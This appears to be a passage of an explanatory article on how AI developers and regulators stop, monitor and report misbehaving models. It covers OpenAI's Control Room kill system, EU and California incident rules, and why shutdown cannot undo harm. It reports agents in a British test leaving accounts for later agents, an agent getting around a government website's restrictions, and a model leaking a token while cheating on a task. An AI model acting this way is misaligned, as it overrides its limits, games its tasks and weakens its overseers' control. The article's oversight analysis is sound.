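In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research work. It cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The cutoff happens in the computers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. If Control Room breaks down, output from the most advanced models stops as well.

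The 35 seconds start when a person or an automatic system gives the order to stop. Under the August rules, up to an hour could pass before that, with 30 minutes for the alert and 30 for staff to check it. OpenAI has since made the system stop a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet. This removes the human delay for one known danger, but a person probably still has to decide when the harm is one that nobody listed. In the British case, agents had three days to act before anyone knew there was something to stop.

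OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, also divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, in their daily work | The model's own training, filters and monitoring |
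| External deployment | The public | The model's own training, filters and later investigations |

The second stage can reveal problems before the public encounters them, because employees use the model for real work. But it gives a barely tested model access to the internet, company messages and OpenAI's own source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI monitors all use of frontier models at this stage, looking especially for attempts to send confidential data elsewhere.

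OpenAI went further in September, when *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases, like those for aircraft or nuclear plants, a distant goal. A written argument helps with unforeseen harms because, when something goes wrong, staff can see which assumption failed and look for other systems that depend on it, as OpenAI did when it stopped runs that had not yet escaped.

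### What the law requires

OpenAI publishes reports of misbehaving models under a voluntary scheme it introduced in September 2026 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The European Union and California have compulsory rules.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation. Software for hiring or credit decisions can be high-risk. The requirement covers some of the feedback loops that Perdomo and colleagues modelled. A substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the developer described the change in the first one, which is similar to how the FDA's plans for medical devices work.

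Developers of high-risk systems must also have a plan for post-market monitoring, the Act's term for collecting and analysing evidence about a system throughout its life. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

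A general chatbot is not automatically high-risk, but separate duties cover the most capable general-purpose models. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

| Rules | In force | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
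| EU, high-risk systems | Not yet, under the agreed delay | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Since August 2025 | Serious incidents and possible remedies | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
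| California, frontier models | Since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |

California's list of critical safety incidents is narrow. It includes loss of control of a model and theft of its weights, but only if they lead to death or injury. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. A model that deceives its own developer to get around controls is also covered, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another company's computers and injured nobody would not count as a loss-of-control incident, though it might qualify under the rule on deception.

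Both sets of rules work best for sudden events. A developer can report a death or a break-in within 15 days of learning about it, but a gradual loss of skill or a growing dependence on a chatbot has no obvious day to start the deadline. Under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, the developer must also have reason to think that the system caused the harm, and the colonoscopy studies show how hard that can be to establish.

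Another California law comes a little closer to counting slow harms. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support, must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The figure will be hard to interpret because it could rise when more users are in distress or when the software gets better at detecting distress.

Reporting deadlines would still improve on some recent practice. According to TechSpot, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website in June 2026, but the authorities did not hear about it until September.

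### What stopping cannot reach

A developer can switch off a model only on computers it controls. Once the developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and a workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues called such models "impossible to retract". The developer can publish a corrected version and ask people to use it, but it cannot make them delete the old one. It also cannot monitor most of what people do with their copies.

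Guardrails for these models therefore have to be in place before release, and users may be able to remove them. In October 2026, AISI tested one such guardrail, leaving dangerous material out of the training data of biological models, and found that it worked but that further training by someone else might undo it.

Stopping an agent also does not undo its earlier actions. One agent in the British test left public messages and working accounts for other agents, and later agents found and used them. Ending the first agent's run would not have prevented this. AISI had to work with GitHub, where the agents had left this material, to remove it and notify the users the agents had contacted.

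In another case, an internal OpenAI model published a researcher's access token, a kind of password, while trying to cheat on a mathematical task. Switching off the model does not make the token secret again, so its owner has to cancel it. Most tokens are easy to cancel, but some other harms cannot be undone. Strangers who have copied a medical record can keep it, and a user who has spent months confiding in a chatbot does not get that time back when the developer replaces it.
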